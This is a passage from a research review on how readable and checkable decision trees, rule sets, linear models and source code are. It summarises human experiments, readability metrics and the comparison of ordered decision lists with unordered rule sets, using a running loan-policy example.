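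One way to avoid these problems is to measure the reader instead of the code. *NRevisit* (2025) uses an eye tracker to count how often a programmer returns to each region of the code. The counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental load estimated from scalp electrodes, far better than any measure of the text. But they measure how one person copes after starting to read, so a developer can't use them to decide in advance which of two generated programs to deploy.

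### Rated readability

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) has the best recent results for predicting what people say about code. Its model is a weighted sum of 11 features. Four are traditional, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two use a language model's numerical representations of text to assess whether the names and operations in a program belong together. The other five are based on surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits when a language model gives the next piece of code a probability p. A misleading name therefore has a higher surprisal than an expected one.

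The test used six data sets with 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated for readability. When each data set was held out in turn and the model's weights were fitted to the other five, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.638. The best competitor, a language model asked for a rating directly, averaged 0.537. The number of statements had a correlation of −0.361 with the actual rankings, so people tended to rate longer code as less readable, but the relationship was weak.

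The average overstates the new model's lead because it gives a data set of just 17 programs, with two ratings each, the same weight as every other. Without that data set, the new model averages 0.59, while a 2011 model based on lines, Halstead's volume and the irregularity of the text averages 0.53. Wang and Barr acknowledge that they chose the 11 features using all six data sets, so the held-out tests weren't fully independent.

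More importantly, the raters scored how readable the code seemed and didn't have to work out what it did. The cookie example shows that code can look readable to someone who doesn't understand it. A high score is a reasonable sign that the text won't put a reviewer off, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer will find a fault in it.

### Running time and memory as stand-ins for readers

The measures so far don't allow a fair comparison between a tree and a neural network, because a neural network has no rules or leaves to count. Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare policies, the models that choose actions for a game or robot, but considered studies with human readers too expensive to run at scale. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well. These policies were ordinary trees, trees whose questions combine several inputs, linear models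 and small neural networks.

The policies were "unfolded" into plain Python, with every operation written out and run one at a time, before their time per action and size in bytes were measured. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, the unfolded linear policy calculates three scores from two inputs and takes the action with the highest score. The first score is 0.969 × s[0] − 30.830 × s[1] + 0.575. Without unfolding, this arithmetic is hidden inside a single library call, and policies of very different sizes in the same class got almost the same measurements.

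After unfolding, trees ran faster than neural networks, but the networks could be smaller in bytes for a similar number of parameters. Neither was better overall. A small network offered the best trade-off between simplicity and score on a simulated moon lander, and a tree did on the video game Pong. Neural networks that were simpler by these measures were also much faster to verify formally.

Kohler and colleagues present their results as support for their method, because older user studies had found trees easier to understand than equations, and Lipton had argued that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. But these two claims support different conclusions, and the method has a measure to match each, so it would have been hard for the results to contradict both. The study included no new readers, so it doesn't show that a policy that runs twice as fast is easier for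 a person to follow.

Measuring the computing resources a program uses can also miss what makes code meaningful. Renaming `C` in the loan program to `has_collateral` makes the program clearer but adds 13 bytes each time the name appears, so it scores worse on size. Unfolding also removes loops that readers rely on. A three-line loop that adds up 360 monthly repayments becomes 360 additions, although a person would much rather read the loop. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that loops are awkward for their method, since a loop whose length depends on the situation would unfold to a different size at every step.

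### Is size good enough anyway?

In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, Alex Freitas argued against using size as the only criterion. Size is a property of a model's syntax and doesn't measure whether the content makes sense to the person who has to use it. "Approve if D" is shorter than any version of the loan policy, but it approves only people who have defaulted. Freitas was also interested in constraints that experts would expect a model to satisfy, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Such constraints can make a model easier to accept without making it smaller.

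Size is useful as a measure because it takes little computation, so a learning algorithm can optimise it. For a decision tree, the algorithm can minimise error rate + λ × number of leaves. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of all cases to be worth adding. A computer can apply this test to millions of candidate trees, whereas asking people about even a hundred would take a major study. Smaller models can also work better on new cases, because they are less able to memorise chance patterns in the training data. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, only policies below a certain complexity solved Pong.

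I find this a convincing reason to limit size, but an algorithm given only a size limit can still shorten code in ways that nobody wants. Wang and Barr give the example of a well-known compact program that works out the day of the week, with a table of month offsets hidden inside a string of characters. Four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles, but all five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score.

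## How do people's speed and accuracy change as trees, tables and rule sets grow?

People take longer to answer questions about a tree or rule set as it grows. The effect on accuracy is less clear. When people could take their time, size made little difference to their accuracy, but they made many more mistakes when a question required them to survey a whole tree or imagine a changed input. All of these experiments used small examples, so they don't show the size at which people can no longer follow a tree or rule set.

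### What makes people slower

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if/then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs (for example, "income plus half of savings is at least 50,000"). Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were fastest, most accurate and most confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

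Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) recount in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that the students also answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were more complex, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the experiment. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a threshold of complexity limits how useful a model can be in practice. Full tables may reach such a threshold early because they grow so quickly.

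A tree can grow without making every question about it harder. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested this with 11 trees that had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. The survey had 98 questions and 69 participants, of whom 52 finished it. They were data-mining experts, other computing specialists and students. Most questions belonged to four tasks:

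- **Classify:** find the class of an animal from a list of its features.
- **Explain:** say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the animal to land in a different class.
- **Validate:** check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class, such as "amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe".
- **Discover:** find the unusual property that sets a few members of a class apart, such as birds that cannot fly.

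| Task | Questions | Participants | Average time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

(The time for "explain" is somewhat inflated, because deeper questions needed more mouse clicks.)

Time depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant with collateral has a depth of one, and a question about an applicant with no collateral, no past default and a low income has a depth of three. For the classification task, adding one step of question depth significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons where the number of leaves and the number of branches per question stayed the same. More leaves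 also made people slower, but only when the question wasn't trivial. A lender could therefore add many branches on the "no collateral" side of the tree without slowing anyone who asks about an applicant with collateral.

For decision sets, the best measurements of time come from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They invented aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one version of the experiment, the rules recommended food for an alien, and in the other they recommended medicine. One line might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Participants did three tasks:

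- **Simulation:** work out a recommendation from the rules and three facts about the alien.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the recommendation would become right or wrong if one of the facts changed.

Separate experiments varied the size of the decision set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation), the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. The researchers either wrote it out in full each time or defined it once under a name. Here is how much time each change added to a correct answer:

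| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more appearance of the relevant facts | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Going from 2 lines to 10 added about eight or nine seconds. Both concept changes had statistically significant effects in both versions. The number of lines and the number of recommendation terms each had a significant effect in one version, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Lage and colleagues had expected names to speed people up. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. In their longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*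 (2019), they say that each named concept appeared only twice, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning a name.

Algorithms that learn decision sets often try to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. Because repetition had little effect, Lage and colleagues suggest concentrating instead on the length of the set and the introduction of new concepts.

### Accuracy depends more on the question

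None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the experiments of Lage and colleagues. People may still read 10 lines less reliably than 2 under ordinary conditions. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think participants therefore took longer on difficult questions instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits, all of whom had already shown that they could follow such rules.

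The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were less than a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. Someone who can work out what the rules recommend may therefore still struggle to tell whether different facts would change the recommendation, such as whether a higher income would have helped a rejected loan applicant.

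Piltaver and colleagues also found that size and depth affected time much more than accuracy. Deeper questions produced more mistakes in every task except classification, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. People classified animals almost perfectly, with only a few mistakes that the researchers attributed to chance, but they got more than a quarter of the "discover" questions wrong, even though the largest tree had just 11 leaves. The "discover" questions required people to scan the entire tree because they didn't know which branch held the unusual animals.

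Expertise mattered most on those same questions. The data-mining experts got 89% of them right, compared with 64% for the students, who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course. The two groups did equally well on the "validate" questions, which mostly involve looking up a claim. A study with only easy questions could therefore make a tree seem equally readable for everyone. The animals may also have made the tasks easier, as familiar names did in Yuan and colleagues' pilot.

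People also took longer and made more mistakes when the statement they were checking contained a negation, and this effect was greater than that of adding depth, leaves or branches. A lender who wants to be sure that the policy never approves applicants with a past default and no collateral is checking a negated statement. Even with a small tree, it may help to rephrase the question positively, for example as "which applicants with a past default does the tree approve?"

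### How many steps can people work through?

To compare trees with neural networks, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted operations per prediction. At each branching point of a tree, their program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison, for a total of three operations. In their example, an input that stops at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that stops at depth 10 takes 32. Both figures fit a simple formula:

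operations = 3 × depth + 2

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and kept the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and confirmed that they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability). The models had two, three or five inputs with no real-world meaning. Participants calculated each model's yes/no answer for one set of input values and then predicted its answer after one of the values changed.

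| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These scores overstate how many people found the answer, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. If everyone who couldn't find the answer guessed, the share who found it is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. That gives 54% for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network on the original input. The network's figure drops to 7% on the changed input, where Slack and colleagues could not distinguish its score from chance.

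The form set out each multiplication and addition for the original input and left blanks for participants to fill in the results. For the changed input, it showed their earlier working but gave no new blanks, so they had to judge what the change would do or redo the calculation elsewhere. They spent much less time on the changed input, which suggests that they didn't repeat the whole calculation.

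People took longer to work through models with more operations, for all three types of model. With trees, they also became clearly less accurate as the number of operations grew. Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regressions and neural networks, perhaps because each covered a narrow range of operation counts or because some participants never understood the task. Working through a neural network sometimes took over half an hour. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them after pilot studies showed how long people took.

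Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. They caution that they had no trees or logistic regressions of similar length, partly because these would have been too big to display, so they can't tell whether people failed because of the number of operations or because the models were neural networks.

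The suggested limit of 100 operations, if it is real, applies to the work of following one input, not to the artifact's size. By the formula above, following a case through a balanced tree with 128 leaves takes 23 operations. A tree would need a depth of about 33 to exceed 100 operations, and a balanced tree that deep would have more than eight billion leaves, too many for anyone to read. The limit therefore helps in judging whether a person can follow one decision, but it is far too high for someone who has to find a fault or rule out a behaviour.

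### Seeing the model can make its mistakes harder to notice

The experiments so far asked people what a model does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. The rounded predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

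In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model any more closely when it was right, even though its estimates were generally better than their own. People who could see a model's weights were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the two unusual apartments. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had similar results.

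Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The later experiments support this explanation. People who could see the weights became better at correcting the mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. The disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual.

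People had trouble with a model that had only eight inputs, although a sum of eight terms is short by any of the usual measures of size. In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw no weights.

The participants were members of the public who had a few minutes with each model, and a professional reviewer might do better. Still, the result weakens the argument that a readable model protects against errors simply because people can see how it works. In this experiment, the model fit an unusual case badly, and a person could notice the mistake only by looking closely at the case. A lender that shows its loan officers the rules might therefore also flag unusual applicants, or ask officers for their own judgement before revealing the model's.

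### Preference is not performance

Some researchers have found that people like longer rules and larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain how this can be true even if size makes a model harder to use. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

To test plausibility, researchers generated 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Most pairs contained a short rule and a longer one. Across several experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they had a weak preference for longer ones. However, nobody had to apply a rule. The researchers had also chosen subjects in which participants couldn't reliably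 judge whether a rule was true, and told them that they didn't have to check. The results therefore show which rules sounded convincing to people who had little basis for judging them.

Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two decision lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms. One has 11 rules with 13 conditions, and its first rule classes any foul-smelling mushroom as poisonous. The other has 7 rules with 35 conditions, and its first rule tests the colour of the veil, the spacing of the gills, bruising, the number of rings and the surface of the stalk. Both lists identify the same 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The researchers think the longer rules look more convincing. A person would presumably classify a mushroom faster with the first list, at least if the mushroom smells foul.

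People can have good reasons for liking the extra conditions. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to medical rules. These are facts that the rule doesn't need but that are much more common in one group of patients than another. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but also mentioning the tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a reader a better idea of what an elephant is. Supporting factors also give experts more to compare with what they already know, which might help them find a fault in the rule.

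But people can also prefer a longer rule because of a mistake in reasoning. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it, such as thinking a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Kliegr, in a thesis based on related experiments, found that people gave too little weight to the number of cases behind a rule. He concluded that more concise rule-based models would reduce many such biases. If he is right, letting users choose the rules they find most convincing may produce a longer rule set and make its readers' judgments more biased.

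The evidence on whole models is mixed. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare the understandability of pairs of trees and rule sets. Fürnkranz and colleagues and Lage and colleagues both cite the results as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, but Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study for a negative correlation between complexity and understandability. Lage and colleagues also mention a small qualitative study from 2013 in which complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. That result concerns understanding, not only preference, and suggests that an artifact can be too short to tell people what they need to know.

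In Piltaver's survey, participants' preferences mostly matched their performance. Over 90% found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10, and across the 11 trees the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average difficulty rating. Format mattered even more to participants than this difference in size. On a scale from −3 to 3, they favoured a diagram over the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31, and the 4-leaf tree over the 10-leaf one by 1.92. Language models usually produce trees as text or code, so drawing them as diagrams may be an easy improvement.

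### The largest artifacts tested

The table gives the largest artifact in each experiment, along with Yuan and colleagues' experiment on the layout of rules.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Largest artifact | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piltaver and colleagues | 69 | Tree with 11 leaves | Classify, explain, validate, discover |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 | Decision set with 10 lines | Simulate, verify, consider a changed fact |
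| Slack and colleagues | 930 | Neural network with five inputs | Simulate, predict the effect of a change |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 | Linear model with eight inputs | Simulate, estimate prices, correct mistakes |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 390 | Two single rules | Choose the more plausible rule |
| Yuan and colleagues | 338 | 18 rules | Look up answers in different layouts |

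Real artifacts are often larger. Kumar and colleagues, for example, obtained sets of up to 74 rules. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of their trees to keep the text legible, and argued that this was no drawback because people rarely use large trees in practice. They warned against applying their conclusions to much larger trees.

Extrapolating from Lage's results, in which each additional line adds about a second, probably underestimates how long people need for large rule sets. By that estimate, a set of 500 rules would take only about nine minutes longer than a set of two. But readers of 500 rules get tired, lose their place and forget what they read at the start, which are minor problems with 10 rules. The estimate also covers only questions about a single case, and a reviewer who wants to rule out a behaviour may have to compare rules that are pages apart.

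The flat accuracy results are even less safe to extrapolate. Suppose a reader misreads one line in 500, independently of the others. The chance of reading all n lines correctly is then 0.998ⁿ. That is 99.6% for 2 lines and 98.0% for 10, a difference that an experiment with 60 or 70 participants would probably miss. For 100 lines it is 82%, and for 500 lines, 37%. The experiments are consistent with this pattern, or with accuracy staying high because readers slow down enough to compensate.

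## Are unordered rules easier to understand than an ordered list?

Unordered rules make it easier to describe everyone who gets a particular decision, according to the best-known experiment on the question. An ordered list is better for working out a single case, because it always gives exactly one answer. Unordered rules can also look simpler than they are, since they often rely on a hidden way of settling conflicts between rules.

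### What "else" hides

Line 2 of the loan list covers fewer people than it seems to, because a rule in a list applies only if every rule above it has failed. The lines below it have hidden conditions too (C is collateral, D a past default and I a high income):

| Line | As written | Full condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D and not C | D and not C | refuse |
| 2 | I | I, and not (D and not C) | approve |
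| 3 | C | C, and not I, and not (D and not C) | approve |
| 4 | otherwise | not C, and not I, and not (D and not C) | refuse |

Some of these conditions can be shortened, but the reader has to work out how. For example, line 1 never applies to anyone with collateral, so the full condition of line 3 simplifies to "C and not I".

Later rules in an ordered list take more work to understand, because each applies only when no earlier rule does. If every rule has c conditions, rule k written out in full involves k × c conditions, including those of the rules before it. Writing out all n rules this way takes c × n(n + 1) / 2 conditions. Ten rules with two conditions each would take 110 conditions instead of 20, and 100 such rules would take 10,100 instead of 200.

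Someone following a single case can mostly ignore the hidden conditions, because they know the applicant's facts and can go down the list to the first line that applies. The conditions matter more to someone who wants to know whom a rule covers. An applicant can get past line 1 by having no past default or by having collateral, so line 2 covers two groups of people with high incomes, and a reader has to keep both in mind.

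### The 2016 experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people cope with these hidden conditions. They recruited 47 Stanford students from a data-mining course, all familiar with "and", "or" and "if-then-else". Each student answered 12 questions about either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records.

Ten true-or-false questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether the student could be "absolutely sure" that the patient had a particular disease. For example, if a rule diagnoses lung cancer in smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness, knowing only that a patient smokes and has such an illness isn't enough to be sure. The other two questions asked students to describe in plain language which patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked each description right or wrong, and the researchers dropped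 the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True/false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true/false question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues summarise the true/false results as 17% more accurate and 22% faster with the set. They also say that descriptions were three times as accurate with the set, but their figures of 81% and 17% give a ratio of nearly five. Students who wrote correct descriptions took 71% less time with the set, but this comparison is unreliable because few students described the list correctly. If half the students saw each form, the list's average of 397 seconds comes from about seven descriptions.

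The mistakes are consistent with order causing the trouble. With both forms, students sometimes described only one of several rules for a disease. With the list, they also forgot the conditions implied by earlier rules or brought in other diseases, for example by writing that someone without a lung cancer diagnosis probably has depression. Most students described both forms as a collection of separate conditions, which is accurate only for the set.

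### Were the two models the same size?

The paper gives an average rule length of 3.17 conditions for the set's 12 rules and 8.46 for the list's 11, but the list's figure counts the conditions of all preceding rules as part of each rule. If the conditions were spread evenly over the 11 rules, each rule as written had only about 1.4.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, without the default | 12 | 11 |
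| Conditions as written | 38 | about 16 |
| Patients left to the default | 13% | 18% |
| Diseases with at least one rule | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The list was therefore less than half as long on the page, but students still did worse with it. Size is unlikely to explain their mistakes, and judging readability by counting the conditions as written can be misleading.

But the two models were learned by different algorithms, contained different rules, and didn't always make the same predictions. The list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. A cleaner experiment would show people one policy in both notations, as with the loan policy. This experiment is still good evidence that order makes a class harder to describe, but the size of the effect could be quite different for another pair of models.

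Grouping may also have helped. In the paper's illustration, the set's rules for each disease are next to each other, while the list's rules for depression are on lines 2, 4 and 6. Anyone can rearrange a set this way, but rearranging a list can change its decisions. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight cases in which the shortest list has three conditions, and grouping the rules by decision requires a fourth.

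### When a list is shorter

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced decision lists as a way to state a general pattern with exceptions. The exceptions go at the top and the general pattern below. The last rule applies to every case still left, so exactly one rule decides each case.

Rivest compared lists with sets in which every rule leads to the same decision and all other cases get a default. He showed that if rules can have at most k conditions, lists can express every policy that these one-decision sets or trees of depth k can, and some that neither can. One step of his proof was wrong, but Kohavi and Benson (1993) repaired it in *Research Note on Decision Lists* and proved a stronger result. For any number of inputs above two, there is a policy that a list can express with at most two conditions per rule, while a one-decision set needs a rule that mentions every input.

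An ordered list never needs more rules than an unordered set whose rules all give the same decision, if both counts include the default. If every rule approves, for example, putting "else" between the rules changes nothing, so the set is already a list. Rossman (2020) describes this relationship in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* and adds that the shortest list never has more lines than the smallest equivalent decision tree has leaves.

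Sometimes the list is far shorter. Suppose a lender sorts an applicant's documents into ten pairs. It approves existing customers who have both documents from any one pair, and new customers who have at least one document from every pair. A list can do this in 22 lines:

- ten lines approve existing customers, one for each complete pair
- one line refuses all other existing customers
- ten lines refuse new customers, one for each pair that is missing entirely
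- the last line approves everyone else

A set containing only rules that approve needs 1,034 rules. Ten cover the existing customers, but a new customer can choose one document from each pair in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each way needs its own rule. A set containing only rules that refuse needs just as many, because existing customers then require the 1,024 rules.

Yu and colleagues measured how often each form did better on real data, using solvers that search for the smallest possible model on 71 public data sets. Some models had to classify all the training data correctly, while "sparse" models could make some mistakes in order to be shorter. The researchers counted each condition and each rule's decision as one item. They measured the explanation of a single case in a set by the length of the matching rule, or the average length if several rules agreed, and in a list by counting every condition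 down to the rule that applied.

| Model | Items in the whole model | Items to explain one case |
|---|---|---|
| List, no training errors | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Set, no training errors | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Sparse list | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sparse set | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Among models without training errors, the lists were much smaller, but the sets gave shorter explanations. Among sparse models, the lists were smaller and also gave shorter explanations, but they averaged only 2.4 items. Even "if A, approve, otherwise refuse" has three items, so many of the sparse lists may have done almost nothing, and the result is little evidence about lists of a useful size.

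The sets were also at a disadvantage because they had no default, and so needed rules for every possible decision. Under this restriction, the loan policy takes 11 items as a set:

- approve if C
- approve if I and not D
- refuse if D and not C
- refuse if not C and not I

With a default, the two approving rules and "otherwise refuse" are enough, so both forms have six items. Part of the lists' size advantage therefore comes from the default line.

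The result also depends on what the solver minimises. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, argue for minimising the number of conditions, because minimising the number of rules can produce very long ones. In the comparison with lists, sets with the fewest possible rules averaged 32.7 items.

### How sets settle conflicts

Unlike the two rules in the loan set, rules that lead to different decisions can conflict. In the rule set that Lakkaraju and colleagues use as an illustration, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high body mass index matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. Nothing in the rules determines which diagnosis the model will give.

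In their experiments, the matching rule with the highest F1 score determined the prediction. This score combines the share of patients covered by the rule who have the disease with the share of patients with the disease whom the rule covers. So the set does have an order. Sorting its rules by F1 score, joining them with "else" and putting the default at the end produces a decision list that makes the same prediction for every patient, as long as no two scores are equal.

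Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, criticize several kinds of rule set for ranking their rules. In their view, a ranking means that each rule applies unless a higher-ranked rule does, and readers can trace this less easily than the order of a list because the ranking isn't shown. In one of their examples, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large airports a 35% chance. A flight on a snowy December evening from a large airport satisfies both. If the first rule ranks higher, the second covers only evening flights from large airports that don't leave in winter snow.

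This also affects how to interpret the 2016 experiment. Strictly, a student could be "absolutely sure" of a diagnosis only after checking that no higher-ranked rule for another disease might apply. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't mention showing students the ranking or asking about ties. If the students didn't have to consider conflicts, they had to account for the exceptions in the list but not those in the set.

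How much this matters depends on how often rules overlap. The default or the tie-break decided 14% to 22% of cases in the 2016 data sets. In the medical data, 13% of patients matched no rule, so the default decided most of these cases. The algorithm also penalised overlap, which reduced ties. Rules that a language model writes one at a time may overlap much more.

Yang and van Leeuwen solve this by dropping the ranking. When a case satisfies several rules, their model predicts from all the training cases that satisfied at least one of them. If the snow rule covered 100 past flights and the evening rule covered 300 others, the estimated chance of delay for a flight that satisfies both is (72 + 105) / 400, or about 44%. Each rule keeps its written meaning, and the learning method favours rules that roughly agree where they overlap. But the estimate can be strange when they disagree. Snow and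 a busy evening might together make a delay more likely than either does alone, yet the model's estimate falls between those of the two rules.

The default has a hidden condition in both ordered lists and unordered sets, because it applies only when no rule matches. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that deciding whether any input can reach a given decision in a list is NP-complete. Their proof uses a list in which every rule refuses and only the default approves. Finding out whether anyone can be approved means searching for an applicant who matches none of the rules. Removing the order wouldn't make that search easier, because the rules all make the same decision, so their order has no effect.

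### Which form for which job?

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, distinguish between working out the likely outcome for a given case and working out which cases lead to a given outcome. Lists suit the first task because a reader can stop at the first rule that applies and be certain of the answer. In a set whose rules can conflict, a reader who finds one matching rule has to keep looking, because a higher-ranked one may appear further down. A one-decision set doesn't have this problem. The 2016 experiment didn't ask students to classify complete cases, so this argument rests on how the two forms work.

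Unordered sets suit the second task, describing a whole class. A reader can collect the rules that lead to a decision and join them with "or", and the experiment suggests that people do this naturally. The description is accurate only if the rules don't conflict or the rule set shows which one takes precedence.

An ordered list may be the easiest form for checking that something never happens, if the line that forbids it comes first. The first line of the loan list refuses every applicant with a past default and no collateral. Since no line comes before it, no such applicant can get a loan, however many lines follow. A reader would have to check every rule in a set of approving rules to be equally sure. A lender can therefore put its most important prohibitions at the top of a list, and a reviewer can confirm them without reading the rest.

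## How much source code can a person read and check?

The experiments on trees and rules used examples that fit on a screen or two. Programmers read much longer texts at work, and since the 1970s software companies have measured how fast they read them and how many faults they find.

### How programmers make sense of code

Suppose a lender's program contains this function:

```
def overdue_balance(loans):
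    total = 0
    for loan in loans:
        if loan.late:
            total = total + loan.amount
    return total
```

A programmer can read the function bottom-up, going line by line to work out that it adds up the amounts of all late loans. In top-down reading, the name suggests a sum of money owed, and an experienced programmer who recognizes the familiar pattern of a total that starts at zero and grows inside a loop may only check that the details fit. A programmer can also trace data and control, for example by finding where the program sets `loan.late` or which code uses the total.

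*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research in which programmers switched between these methods depending on what they needed to know. It builds on Stanley Letovsky's model, in which a reader gradually forms a picture of what the program is for, what the code does, and how the two connect. Reviewers look for faults by comparing that picture with the solution they expected or the one they would have preferred.

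Top-down reading is fast because the reader skips details, but this means the reader can miss a fault. In the function above, `loan.amount` might be the sum originally lent, which is much more than a customer who has repaid most of the loan still owes. The name and the shape of the code both look right, so only a reader who traces `loan.amount` back to its definition will notice.

Laboratory experiments give little guidance on what makes code easier to read. Results on names, comments and function length conflict, with some experiments finding a benefit, some harm and some hardly any effect. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) examined the evidence behind factors that researchers often worry about. For programming experience, 37 pieces of evidence supported an effect and 12 went against it, but for program length the counts were 6 and 7. Of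 the evidence that researchers had cited, 94% didn't meet the review's criteria.

Length may explain some of the confusion. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* reports that the number of lines in a function correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension, and that comments tend to appear in large, complex code. A researcher who compares commented with uncommented functions from real projects could therefore conclude that comments make code harder to understand, when people added them because the code was already difficult. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the same rules in different layouts, but their participants only had to look things up.

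### Most of a programmer's time goes on understanding

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese companies for a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers spent 58% of their time understanding programs, 24% navigating them, and 5% editing code. The share spent on understanding was smaller for senior developers than for junior ones, and larger for people maintaining an existing program than for those building a new one.

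The software counted most pauses of one second to five minutes as comprehension, so the 58% probably includes some daydreaming. But two developers who reviewed recordings of their own work agreed closely with the software's classification.

Developers spent much of this time on things other than code. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. The developers used a web browser in 171 of them and a programming tool in 144. Like the developer in Scalabrino's cookie example, they often needed facts that the code didn't contain.

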